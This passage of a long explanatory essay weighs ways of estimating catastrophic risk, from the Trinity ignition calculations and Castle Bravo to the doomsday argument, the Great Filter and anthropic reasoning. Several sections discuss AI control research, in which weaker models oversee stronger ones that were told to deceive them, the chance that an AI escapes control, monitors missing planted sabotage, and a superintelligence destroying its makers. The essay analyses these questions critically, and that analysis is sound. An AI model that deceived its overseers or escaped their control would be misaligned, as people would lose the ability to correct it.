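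Bethe doubted that anyone had calculated such a probability. He told Horgan that Compton never saw his calculations, or Konopinski's much better ones. When Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, revived the figure in 1975, Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Ignition, he wrote, "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". But he was recalling events from thirty years earlier, and soon after the war, writing for the public, Bethe (1946) had called the concern "very well taken" and said it needed examining in great detail. LA-602 still supports him on the main point, because it gives a ratio of energies, which is not a probability, and nobody at Los Alamos is known to have converted it into one.

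Some people now tell the story of the first atomic test as one of recklessness. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. The number soon passed 1,200, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. One signatory, the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao, warned in a comment that rivalry with China could push developers into terrible risks. Zhao compared them with the Manhattan Project scientists, who supposedly thought they might ignite all the oxygen in the atmosphere and went ahead with the test anyway.

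Before they had a bomb to test, the physicists had already worked out whether one could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. Fermi did offer bets on it at the Trinity site, but Bethe remembered this as a joke to relieve the tension. When Horgan asked whether he had thought about the danger as he watched the explosion, Bethe said no. He had worried that a part he helped design would fail and the bomb would fizzle.

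The summer of 1942 would make a better comparison, because Oppenheimer and Compton briefly took the danger seriously while fear of a German bomb gave them a strong reason to press on. Zhao's worry about a race is reasonable even without the story. The accurate version sharpens the contrast with AI, because the physicists had a calculation that settled the matter and AI developers have none.

### The reaction they left out

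Eight years after LA-602, designers at the same laboratory seriously misjudged a fusion reaction. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons (6 million tons of TNT), but the actual yield was 15 megatons. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died.

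The physicist Michael Nielsen, who worked at Los Alamos in the 1990s, explains the mistake in *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026). The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. When a neutron strikes lithium-6, it produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers believed that the other form, lithium-7, would do nothing, but the fast neutrons in the explosion turned it into tritium too, which almost tripled the yield. Nielsen is glad that physicists made this mistake about lithium and not about nitrogen, whose fusion they had feared might ignite the atmosphere.

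Luck was only part of the difference. Konopinski and his colleagues gave the uncertain reaction the largest value it could plausibly have, while the Bravo designers in effect set theirs to zero. About 40 per cent of the bomb's lithium was lithium-6. If the designers had assumed that all the lithium would burn alike, they would have counted two and a half times as much fuel, and scaling the predicted 6 megatons in proportion would have given 15, the actual yield. The exact match is a coincidence, because yields don't scale so simply, but the designers would have expected a much larger explosion.

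However, a policy of exaggerating doubtful figures would not have helped here, because the designers thought they knew how lithium-7 behaved. Any worst-case calculation about AI has the same weakness, since people can choose pessimistic values only for the dangers they have thought of.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculation of risk can't include the chance that it is itself mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a simple way to take that chance into account. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. Then

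$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A).$$

The vertical bar means "given that". A safety report supplies only *P*(*X* | *A*), the chance of disaster if its own reasoning is correct. Ord and his colleagues take a report that puts this at one in a billion. They suppose that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is again one in a thousand. The second term is then

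$$10^{-3}\times10^{-3}=10^{-6},$$

so the real chance is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, which means that making the original calculation more precise would hardly change it.

One in a thousand is a low figure for the chance that a safety report is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and a paper can be wrong without being retracted. In hospitals, where staff know that a mistake could kill a patient, about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses are wrong. Physicists checking a safety report have more time than nurses, but their calculations are harder.

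The formula helps to resolve Bethe's disagreement with people who wanted a probability. If the physics was right, he was entitled to call ignition impossible, and *P*(*X* | *A*) is zero. The second term remains, and it depends on how reliable physicists' arguments of that kind are, which nuclear physics can't determine.

Ord and colleagues tested their point on particle colliders. Before Brookhaven National Laboratory switched on the machine that Wilczek's panel had reviewed, some people feared it might produce a strangelet, a clump of matter that could convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself until it consumed the planet. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion for each year of operation. The argument had about thirty steps. If each had even a one in ten thousand chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 per cent, more than a million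 times larger than the reported risk. This made two in a billion hard to take literally, although it wouldn't make the risk of disaster 0.3 per cent, because a faulty argument can still have a true conclusion.

In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the argument relied on the Earth's survival without allowing for the fact that nobody could have observed its destruction. Their correction put the risk below one in a trillion a year. The result was reassuring, but the flaw showed that a safety report by eminent physicists could contain an important gap that experts missed for years.

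Safety researchers can reduce this problem by giving several arguments that don't depend on one another. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano did this when people feared that the Large Hadron Collider would create microscopic black holes that could swallow the Earth. Their first argument was that, under accepted theory, such black holes would evaporate at once. If that is wrong, they should keep an electric charge, and the Earth would already have captured similar ones made by cosmic rays and survived. If both arguments fail, the black holes would either take longer to swallow the Earth than it will last, or would long ago have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent one in a hundred chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. LA-602 had some of this strength too, because even if its estimate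 of the radiation losses was wrong, no bomb could have heated enough air.

Ord and colleagues still thought that the collider's safety report needed more work. Destroying the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths from an experiment, the chance of disaster must stay below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the report's argument had only a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be under 0.15 per cent, and nobody had a good reason to put it that low. Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everyday acts such as dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove them safe. Dropping a pencil has no plausible way of ending the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel.

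### The Compton constant

Tegmark's appeal to AI companies accompanied a paper he had written with three students at MIT, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025). It defines the Compton constant as the probability that a superintelligent AI will escape human control. The paper studies oversight in which a weaker but trusted AI supervises a stronger one that may be working against it. The researchers had AI models of different abilities play four simple games, each between an overseer and an opponent, and fitted curves to the results.

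The curves give the overseer's chance of success for any gap in ability. Engels and colleagues measured ability with chess-style ratings from a website where people compare chatbots' answers. For a gap of 400 points, at which people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven, they reported fitted success rates from 9.4 per cent in the hardest game to 51.7 per cent in the easiest. The rates fell as the gap widened. An overseer guessing at random would win the easiest game half the time, so 51.7 per cent shows almost no ability to oversee.

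The researchers acknowledged that this establishes little. Their games were much simpler than real oversight. They had told the models to deceive, whereas a truly deceptive system might have learned to do so in training, and an AI that is good at playing an escaping machine may not be able to escape. They proposed supervising much stronger systems through a chain in which each AI, once checked, supervises a slightly stronger one. But they played only single rounds, and calculated the chain's chance of success by multiplying the chances for each step. If the steps in a real chain depend on one another, errors could grow or shrink along the way. The researchers presented the work as a small beginning and hoped that more realistic experiments would eventually provide an estimate of the Compton constant.

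Tegmark told The Guardian that he had made calculations like Compton's and found a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The paper's main text makes no such estimate. Its nearest figure is 90.6 per cent, the overseer's failure rate in the hardest game. If the 90 per cent came from there, it measures how often one AI beat another in a simplified contest, at one chosen gap in ability. The equivalent figure for the easiest game is 48.3 per cent.

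Even the historical number behind the name is uncertain. Engels and colleagues, who call the Compton story apocryphal, give his figure as less than three in 100,000. The Guardian and Horgan give it as slightly less than one in three million, and Buck's article gives it as three in a million. The largest figure is ninety times the smallest. Nobody's argument depends on which is right, but people seldom disagree this much about a number that someone has measured and others have used.

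Like LA-602, the oversight paper assumes the worst in one respect, by treating the stronger AI as an opponent. But the physicists knew that fusion could not release more energy than the nuclei contained, so they could set an upper limit on the danger without testing a bomb. No conservation law limits how persuasive or inventive a machine can be. The paper's fitted curves describe how existing models played, and a more capable model might find a strategy that none of them tried.

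### How long control would last

A single probability of escape also leaves out how often people take the risk. Engels and colleagues therefore borrowed the mathematics of radioactive decay. If developers must bring a new system under control at regular intervals of length τ, and each attempt fails with probability *p*, the chance of still being in control after time *t* is

$$P(t)=(1-p)^{t/\tau}.$$

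Setting this to one half gives the half-life of control:

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln(1-p)}\,\tau.$$

With *p* at 10 per cent, the half-life is 6.6 rounds, and at 1 per cent it is 69. At 10 per cent, people have an even chance of keeping control for 6.6 years if each round lasts a year, and for 66 years if each lasts a decade. The formula shows that even a small risk becomes large if people keep repeating it, which is hard to see from a single p(doom). A slowdown of the sort requested in *Pacing the Frontier* could give people more time by lengthening the rounds, even if no single attempt became safer. Researchers might use that time to lower *p*.

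The decay law works for atoms because an atom that has survived for a thousand years is no more or less likely to decay tomorrow than a new one. Attempts to control AI are unlikely to be so uniform. Suppose a method of oversight is equally likely to fail in none of the rounds or in 20 per cent of them, and nobody knows which. The average failure rate in the first round is 10 per cent, as before. With a constant 10 per cent, the formula gives only a 0.5 per cent chance of still being in control after fifty rounds. The correct answer is about 50 per cent, because there is an even chance that the method never fails. The formula could also overestimate the chance of staying in control. If each new system is harder to oversee than the last, *p* rises with every round and the half-life is shorter than the formula predicts.

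### Doubting a high estimate

The formula used for the collider report also applies to Tegmark's 90 per cent. Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument raises very low estimates and lowers very high ones. Here *A* is the statement that the games are a good guide to controlling a real superintelligence. The table sets the risk at 90 per cent if *A* is true and shows the overall risk for several values of the other two quantities. These values are invented to illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates.

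| Chance that the games are a good guide | Risk is 1% if they aren't | Risk is 10% if they aren't | Risk is 50% if they aren't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 82% | 86% |
| 50% | 46% | 50% | 70% |
| 20% | 19% | 26% | 58% |

Other beliefs about AI make little difference to the answer for someone who trusts the games. If someone gives the games only a 20 per cent chance of being a good guide, the answer ranges from 19 to 58 per cent, depending mostly on what they thought about AI risk before reading the paper. Given the limitations that Engels and colleagues list, the bottom row seems closer to a reasonable reader's position than the top one. So the calculation can't settle a disagreement between an optimist and a pessimist, though it gives the optimist some reason for concern. Even with the lowest risk in the table, a one in five chance that the games are a good guide implies an overall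 risk far above what a regulator would accept from another industry.

Allowing for a possible flaw also changes a high estimate by a much smaller factor than a low one. In Ord's example, it multiplied a chance of one in a billion by a thousand. The most sceptical assumptions in the table divide Tegmark's figure by less than five. A collider report that underestimates the chance of error may be wrong by several orders of magnitude, while a forecaster who overstates a high risk may still have identified a serious one.

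### Why ask for a number anyway

Other dangerous industries already have to meet numerical standards. Engels and colleagues cite American limits of one in 100,000 per hour of flight for fatalities and one in 10,000 per year for damage to a nuclear reactor's core. To show that a design meets such a standard, engineers have to list the ways it could fail and estimate how likely each is. Other people can then look for missing failures and dispute the estimates, which they can't do when a company says only that it feels confident. Tegmark hopes that if several companies calculated the Compton constant and agreed on it, the result would create the political will for international safety rules.

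Aviation and nuclear power also have accident records to check the calculations against. Airliners fly tens of millions of hours a year, so investigators soon learn if a calculated accident rate is too low. Power reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, two and a half times the American limit, though American rules applied to only some of those reactors. At Fukushima, a single tsunami flooded the backup power supplies of several reactors at once. A calculation that treated those failures as independent would have made such an accident look almost impossible.

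Nobody can build up a record of losing control of superintelligent machines, because people might not survive the first loss. But developers can count smaller failures. Ord and colleagues recommend checking a risk model against lesser accidents that happen more often, having other people repeat the calculation independently, and appointing one team to assess the risk objectively and another to try to show that the danger is real. An AI company could predict how often its monitoring would miss planted sabotage, let outsiders test the prediction, and publish both the predicted and measured rates. This wouldn't measure the Compton constant, the chance of losing control, but if a company badly misjudged how often its monitoring fails, there would be little reason to trust its estimate of that chance.

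Companies could also say how much risk would make them stop, as Compton does in Buck's story. They would not need a theory of superintelligence to do so. Experts still disagree widely about the probability. Engels and colleagues cite Amodei's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent and the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that it is negligible. A company that stated its limit before calculating its own risk would find it harder to adjust the limit to fit the result.

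## What can our own survival and the silence of the sky tell us about AI risk?

Superintelligent machines have no accident record, so some physicists and philosophers have looked for indirect evidence about humanity's prospects. They start from the facts that people are still here and that astronomers have found no sign of any other civilisation. Both facts are subject to an observation selection effect, because nobody would be here to think about them if humanity had died out or another civilisation had taken over the Earth long ago.

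### Allowing for the observer

Cosmologists encountered observation selection effects through a numerical coincidence. The electrical attraction between a proton and an electron is about 10<sup>39</sup> times as strong as their gravitational attraction. The age of the universe, measured in the time light takes to cross a proton, is a number of roughly similar size. In 1937 the physicist Paul Dirac took this as a sign that gravity weakens as the universe ages. Robert Dicke, another physicist, offered a simpler explanation in 1961. Life needs carbon, which earlier stars had to make, and it needs stars that are still burning. Observers should therefore appear when the universe is about as old as a typical star gets, and the physics of stars puts that age near the observed number. In 1974 Brandon Carter, a theorist of black holes, generalized this reasoning into the principle that we should expect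 to observe only conditions that allow observers to exist.

Carter's principle doesn't specify how large a correction to make, and philosophers have proposed two rules for deciding this. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who ever exist. Under the self-indication assumption, you should also treat your own existence as evidence that there are many observers, by multiplying the probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers it predicts.

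Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates one person, in room 1. On tails it creates 100 people, in rooms 1 to 100. You wake up knowing all this but not your room number. Under self-sampling, heads and tails are still equally likely. Under self-indication, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. Then you see that you are in room 1, which was certain on heads and had a one in a hundred chance on tails. Under self-sampling, the odds are now 100 to 1 for heads. Under self-indication, the two factors of 100 cancel and the odds are even.

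### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument treats our place in human history like the room number. Carter thought of it first but didn't publish it, according to *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of a 2002 book by Nick Bostrom. The philosopher John Leslie published it in 1989, and the Princeton astrophysicist Richard Gott published his own version in 1993.

Gott assumes only that you are looking at something at no special moment in its life. There is then a 95 per cent chance that you are in the middle 95 per cent of that life, with at least a fortieth of it behind you and at least a fortieth to come. If exactly a fortieth has passed, the future is 39 times as long as the past. If exactly a fortieth remains, the future is a 39th as long. With 95 per cent confidence, therefore,

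$$\frac{t_{\text{past}}}{39}<t_{\text{future}}<39\,t_{\text{past}}.$$

When Gott saw the Berlin Wall in 1969, it was 8 years old. The rule puts its remaining life at between two and a half months and 312 years, and it came down 20 years later.

For humanity, the doomsday argument usually counts births instead of years, because a randomly chosen person is more likely to live when the population is large. The Population Reference Bureau (PRB), an American research group, estimates in *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* that about 117 billion people had been born by 2022. Gott's rule then gives

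$$\frac{117\text{ billion}}{39}=3\text{ billion}\;<\;\text{future births}\;<\;39\times117\text{ billion}\approx4.6\text{ trillion}.$$

By PRB's figures, about 141 million people were born each year between 2010 and 2022. At that rate, the range is 21 to about 32,000 years.

The 117 billion is a rough figure. PRB notes that no population data exist for more than 99 per cent of human history, and it estimates that nearly half of all births occurred before the year 1. Bostrom's chapter used 60 billion, about half as many, but the range is so wide that the difference hardly matters. The choice of what to count matters much more. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007) counts years, while *Doomsday Argument with Strong Self-Sampling Assumption* counts years of human life, which gives less weight to the many people who died young.

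| What to count | Total so far | Even chance that humanity ends within |
|---|---|---|
| Years since the species began | 200,000 | 200,000 years |
| Births | 117 billion | About 830 years |
| Years of life lived | 1 to 2 trillion | About 200 years |

Gott tested the rule on all 313 national leaders in power on the day his 1993 paper appeared. It was right for 295 of the 312 whose cases had been settled, close to the promised 95 per cent. This supports the rule for someone who knows only how long a thing has lasted, but people usually know more. After Bill Clinton's first 127 days as president, the rule predicted between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. Using the constitution and the records of earlier presidents, Gott narrowed this to between 226 and 2,796 days, and Clinton left after 2,795. Gott accepts that such records improve estimates, but he uses his rule for humanity because we have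 none for other intelligent species. Bostrom replies that we still know a good deal about what might kill us, and that a forecast should use it.

Leslie's version does. It begins with a probability based on ordinary evidence and then adjusts it. In Bostrom's example, someone thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that 200 billion people will ever live and a 95 per cent chance that 200 trillion will. Under self-sampling, any particular place in the birth order is 1,000 times likelier if the total is 200 billion. The probability of the smaller total becomes

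$$\frac{0.05\times1000}{0.05\times1000+0.95}\approx98\%.$$

### Replies to the argument

Self-indication cancels this shift, as it did for the person in room 1. It multiplies the odds of the larger total by 1,000, because that total contains 1,000 times as many people, and so returns the probability of the smaller total to 5 per cent. But self-indication leads to strange conclusions elsewhere. Suppose physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between two theories of the universe, one of which predicts a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher who accepts self-indication could tell them the experiment is unnecessary, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. *Is Many Likelier Than Few?* finds none of the arguments for self-indication compelling and calls the assumption ad hoc.

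Another reply is that humans may not be the only observers. If there are many civilisations, each has early members, whether it lasts or not. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) explains that being early in our own civilisation is therefore no reason to think it will be one of the short-lived ones. But our being early still suggests that long-lived civilisations are rare everywhere, which is a weaker form of the original argument. With many reasonable starting assumptions, this version is only mildly pessimistic.

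The conclusion also depends on who counts as an observer. Leslie thought that people could choose, and could leave out descendants with three arms or godlike intelligence. But if the argument covers only people like us, a peaceful change into something else would end the series just as extinction would. Bostrom notes that someone who draws a numbered ball from an urn doesn't know the number beforehand, whereas nobody has ever known everything else about humanity's prospects without knowing their own place in history. It is therefore unclear whether the calculation for urns applies to people.

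### The Great Filter

Robin Hanson, who studied physics before he became an economist, argued in the 1990s from the silence of the sky. Before anything from a dead planet can spread visibly across space, life has to begin, become complex and then intelligent, and build a civilisation that lasts long enough to expand. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) puts the number of stars in the visible universe at about 10<sup>24</sup>. If *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*n*</sub> are the chances of completing each step, the fact that we see nobody suggests that

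$$10^{24}\times p_1\times p_2\times\dots\times p_n\lesssim1.$$

Some of the steps must therefore be extremely hard, and Hanson called whatever makes them hard the Great Filter. If the hard steps are behind us, we have been lucky and may have a long future. If they are ahead, almost every civilisation that gets as far as ours fails. Bostrom therefore hoped that Mars would turn out to be lifeless. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) explains that finding primitive life on a neighbouring planet would suggest that the early steps are easy, which makes a later filter more likely.

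A technology could be the filter only if nearly every advanced civilisation discovered it and it destroyed nearly all of them. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* shows how a small yearly risk could destroy that many. Suppose a million people in each civilisation can make a germ that would destroy it, and each has a one in a billion chance of doing so in any year. Each civilisation's yearly risk of destruction is then 0.1 per cent. Half of all civilisations are gone after 700 years, and only one in 10<sup>24</sup> is left after 56,000 years. The calculation assumes a constant risk, so a civilisation that learned to control it would escape.

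The silence is weak evidence for a danger ahead, because the early steps could account for all of it. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's work on the Drake equation left a good chance that nobody else exists in our galaxy. Suppose that someone thinks it equally likely that the early steps are nearly impossible or that they are easy, and separately gives a 10 per cent chance that something destroys almost every civilisation at our stage. If such a danger exists, we would expect silence either way. If it doesn't, we would expect silence only if the early steps are nearly impossible. Observing silence therefore raises the 10 per cent to

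$$\frac{0.10}{0.10+0.90\times0.5}\approx18\%.$$

Katja Grace reached a gloomier conclusion in a 2010 thesis. Its abstract, quoted in *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015), reports that three popular rules for reasoning about one's own place all imply a higher risk of extinction than people had thought. *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* explains the version that uses self-indication. If the filter comes late, many more civilisations reach our stage, so many more people have experiences like ours. If an early filter would leave one such civilisation in the visible universe and a late filter would leave a billion, self-indication makes the late filter a billion times more likely than it seemed before.

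*SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument* takes up the puzzle of why self-indication cancels the doomsday argument but produces another one. The first argument compares futures of different lengths, and the second compares possible locations of the filter. The filter's location affects how many people are at our stage now, but how long a civilisation lasts after our stage doesn't, so self-indication favours neither short nor long futures.

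*The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* shows how self-indication, the rule behind Grace's conclusion, can also undermine it. A civilisation that survived and spread could run vast numbers of simulations of people at our stage. Self-indication would then favour our being in one of those simulations, which requires that some civilisation got past the filter. Because considering this possibility shifts the rule's conclusion from near-certain doom to near-certain simulation, the rule is a poor basis for estimating risk.

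### AI as the filter

Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposed that AI is the late filter. Garrett, a radio astronomer at the University of Manchester, argues that AI develops much faster than space travel, so every civilisation meets superintelligence while it still lives on one planet. He concludes that civilisations typically send radio signals for only 100 to 200 years. In the Drake equation, he uses 0.1 for the combined astronomical factors and 0.1 for the combined chances of life, intelligence and technology. The number of civilisations now sending signals in our galaxy is then

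$$N\approx0.1\times0.1\times L=0.01\,L,$$

or one to two if the lifetime *L* is 100 to 200 years. That fits the failure to find any.

However, the lifetime is an assumption, and many other values also fit the silence. If civilisations lasted 10,000 years, there would be 100 of them among the galaxy's 100 billion or more stars. A survey Garrett cites covered 1,327 nearby stars and had about a one in a million chance of including any of the hundred. Garrett also calls his figure of 0.1 for life and intelligence optimistic and notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. If the figure were one in a million, the galaxy would probably contain no other civilisation, even with lifetimes of a million years.

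The main objection is that an AI which destroyed its makers would still be there. Garrett suggests that a superintelligence might kill them with an engineered virus, which wouldn't harm the machine. He grants that machines would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread through the galaxy, so his filter only works if they are destroyed too. That is hard to satisfy, because his own formula implies that a new civilisation appears every century, or ten million in the past billion years. A machine civilisation spreading at 1 per cent of the speed of light would cross the galaxy in about ten million years. If even one of those civilisations had produced such machines early enough, they could have reached us by now.

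Perhaps the machines survive but don't want to expand. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) considers the suggestion that people dream of conquering space for prestige, a motive a rational machine wouldn't share. It accepts this but argues that a machine could have other reasons to expand, such as preserving knowledge or guarding against disaster. Such a machine might send out small probes that nobody would notice. That would explain the silence, but we then couldn't conclude from the silence that the galaxy is dead.

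Garrett's proposal remains possible only if AI destroys civilisations early, for instance by escalating a nuclear war, while the machines still depend on people for power and repairs. In the classic fear about loss of control, the AI instead takes over and keeps operating. If a late filter exists, it is therefore more likely to be something that leaves no survivors, such as an engineered germ, than an AI that takes over and expands.

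### Grabby aliens

Hanson and three colleagues later developed a model in which expanding civilisations exist but haven't reached us yet. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) calls them "grabby", because they expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy.

The model starts with the question of why we appeared so early. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, but most stars are small and will burn for trillions of years. If intelligent life requires *n* steps that are each very unlikely, the chance that a planet has completed them by time *t* grows roughly as *t*<sup>*n*</sup>. With six such steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times more likely to produce intelligence. Nearly all intelligent life should then appear in the distant future. Grabby civilisations would explain why we are here now, because no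 new intelligent life can evolve once they have filled the universe, so we had to appear before then.

The model has three parameters: the number of hard steps, how often grabby civilisations appear, and how fast they expand. Its designers think they can estimate each to within about a factor of four. Fast expansion would explain why we see no grabby civilisations. If one starts a billion light years away and expands at 90 per cent of the speed of light, its light takes a billion years to reach us and the civilisation arrives only about 110 million years later, which leaves little time to see it coming. An empty sky is therefore compatible with machines expanding through distant galaxies, but not with the many nearby civilisations in Garrett's account.

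These conclusions depend on small stars having habitable planets. Such stars often produce violent flares, and if those flares prevent life, we aren't unusually early and there is nothing for the model to explain. A commenter on *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* adds that habitable places differ in how much energy they supply to life, as well as how long they last. The model also doesn't distinguish between a civilisation that expands and an AI that has replaced one, so it can't be used to estimate how often AI destroys its makers.

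### Anthropic shadow

Selection effects may also distort the lessons of our own past. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that survivors underrate the kinds of catastrophe that could have killed them. Imagine 1,000 planets with intelligent life. On each, there is a 50 per cent chance of a giant volcanic eruption, and the inhabitants have a 10 per cent chance of surviving one. Eruptions strike 500 planets, and life survives on 50 of those. Observers remain on 550 planets, but only 50 of them, or 9 per cent, find an eruption in their past. The true chance is 5.5 times higher. If *P* is the chance of the catastrophe and *Q* the chance of surviving it, the ratio is

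$$\eta=\frac{1-P+PQ}{Q}.$$

As *Q* approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the historical record is no guide to events that nobody could have survived. The bias is smaller where other evidence exists. For example, astronomers can count the asteroids near Earth without relying on old craters.

*Against anthropic shadow* denies that survivors need to correct their estimates. Suppose that a catastrophe kills nobody but may turn the sky permanently from blue to green. People who still see a blue sky will tend to have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate would suggest. But a blue sky is also more likely where catastrophes are rare, and the two effects cancel exactly. Let λ be the unknown rate of catastrophes, *k* the number in the record, and *Q* the chance that the sky stays blue after each one. Then

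$$P(k\text{ catastrophes, blue sky}\mid\lambda)=P(k\text{ catastrophes}\mid\lambda)\times Q^{k}.$$

The historical record alone is enough to tell a high rate from a low one. The colour of the sky doesn't help, because the factor *Q*<sup>*k*</sup> is the same for every rate λ.

*Against anthropic shadow* uses a game of Russian roulette to argue that survival is evidence about risk. Defenders of the shadow can object that nobody could have observed the alternative, but the same is true in the game. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and survive. From the start of the game, players who keep the same gun for a second round have about a 50 per cent chance of surviving both rounds, while players who switch have about one in 1,000. Keeping the gun would be no better than switching if survival were not evidence about which gun you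 had. According to the paper, the shadow returns only if there are many inhabited planets and we count as observers only those living at the same point in their planet's history, a restriction that is hard to justify.

The critics seem to be right, at least for anyone using the past to make a decision. The dispute matters for judging how dangerous the Cold War was. Suppose someone in 1950 thought the chance of extinction in the coming decades was either 10 or 90 per cent, and considered the two equally likely. Humanity's survival should have led them to favour the lower figure by 9 to 1. The dispute matters much less for AI, because no earlier generation lived alongside superintelligent machines. Ćirković and colleagues themselves note that deep history generally contains little information about dangers that people create.

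### What the age of the Earth can rule out

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) looked for evidence unaffected by this kind of bias. Their paper supplied the correction to the collider safety report. For most of the disasters they considered, they could use other planets as evidence. If stray particles often turned planets into black holes or strange matter, we would expect to find damaged ones, but the planets from Mercury to Neptune are intact.

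That doesn't work for vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody could see it coming, so they used the dates when planets form. If such events strike a region once every τ years on average, the chance that it is still untouched at time *t* is *e*<sup>−*t*/τ</sup>. Let *f*(*t*) be the rate at which habitable planets form at time *t* after the Big Bang. The formation dates that observers find for their own planets should then follow

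$$f^{*}(t)\propto f(t)\,e^{-t/\tau}.$$

If the average time before a cosmic catastrophe destroys or sterilizes a planet, τ, were short, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed rather late, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that τ is at least 1.1 billion years. If nature produces the relevant collisions at least 1,000 times as often as colliders do, it follows that the risk of colliders causing such a catastrophe is at most one in a trillion a year.

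*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, by the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent, identifies an error in that argument. An asteroid can destroy only a planet that already exists, so a planet's chance of surviving asteroids for its first 4.6 billion years is the same whether it formed early or late. Its formation date therefore gives no information about how often asteroids strike. The method works only for catastrophes that would also have prevented the planet from forming. Vacuum decay might do that, but most others wouldn't. Kent also pointed out that, on cautious assumptions, natural collisions might be only ten times as frequent as those in colliders.

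Even a perfect version of this bound would not cover AI that we build ourselves. Collisions like those in a collider have happened many times in nature, but advanced AI has never existed on Earth, so 4.6 billion years without a disaster are no evidence about its risks. Tegmark and Bostrom state that their bound does not apply to disasters that become possible only with new technology. It was meant to cover machines that other civilisations might send here, since their list of natural dangers includes an attack by "a hostile space-colonizing robot race".

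### How far to move an estimate

Gott's rule can be turned into a probability of extinction by a given date. If *B* people have been born so far, the chance that fewer than *y* more will follow is

$$\frac{y}{B+y}.$$

At recent birth rates, about 10 billion more people will be born by 2100, so the rule puts the chance that humanity ends before then at about 8 per cent. That covers every cause, including asteroids and nuclear war. Carlsmith's revised estimate for AI alone is higher, at more than 10 per cent by 2070, so the rule gives him no reason to raise it. He shouldn't lower it either, because the rule doesn't include any evidence about AI.

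Leslie's version can produce a much larger shift, but it raises the probability of every early end to humanity by the same factor. Someone who thought AI was twice as dangerous as engineered germs would still think so afterwards, and would have no new reason to move money from one problem to the other. If conscious machines count as observers, the argument may even lower the probability we should assign to an AI takeover, because a takeover that led to trillions of such machines would be the kind of long future that the argument makes less probable.

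*Doomsday rings twice* (Mogensen, 2019) examines a related argument based on importance instead of birth order. If humanity has a vast future, the people alive at a turning point such as the arrival of advanced AI could be among the most important who ever live. It seems very unlikely beforehand that we would be those people, which is a reason to suspect that the future won't be vast. Mogensen finds that this argument avoids the main flaw in the older one, but that we still don't have to accept its conclusion because we might instead be wrong about how important we are.

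All these arguments together should hardly change our estimate of the risk from AI. The doomsday argument depends on a choice between the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions, which no experiment can settle, and the silence of the sky has too many other explanations. Evidence from AI systems themselves doesn't have these problems. If a company finds that its monitors miss half of the sabotage planted to test them, that is a reason for concern under either assumption.

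## How did the size of the universe enter the case for AI safety?

The size of the universe entered the debate through the question of how bad a catastrophe would be, whereas the doomsday argument and the Great Filter are attempts to estimate how likely one is. If people could one day settle other galaxies, extinction would prevent far more lives than the Earth alone could ever hold. Bostrom (2003) quantified this idea in *Astronomical Waste*.

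### Lives per second

Bostrom began with the Virgo Supercluster, a collection of galaxies that includes our own and holds about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. He took from an unpublished manuscript the estimate that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second. A human brain, he assumed, performs at most about 10<sup>17</sup>. The number of human minds that could run at once is then

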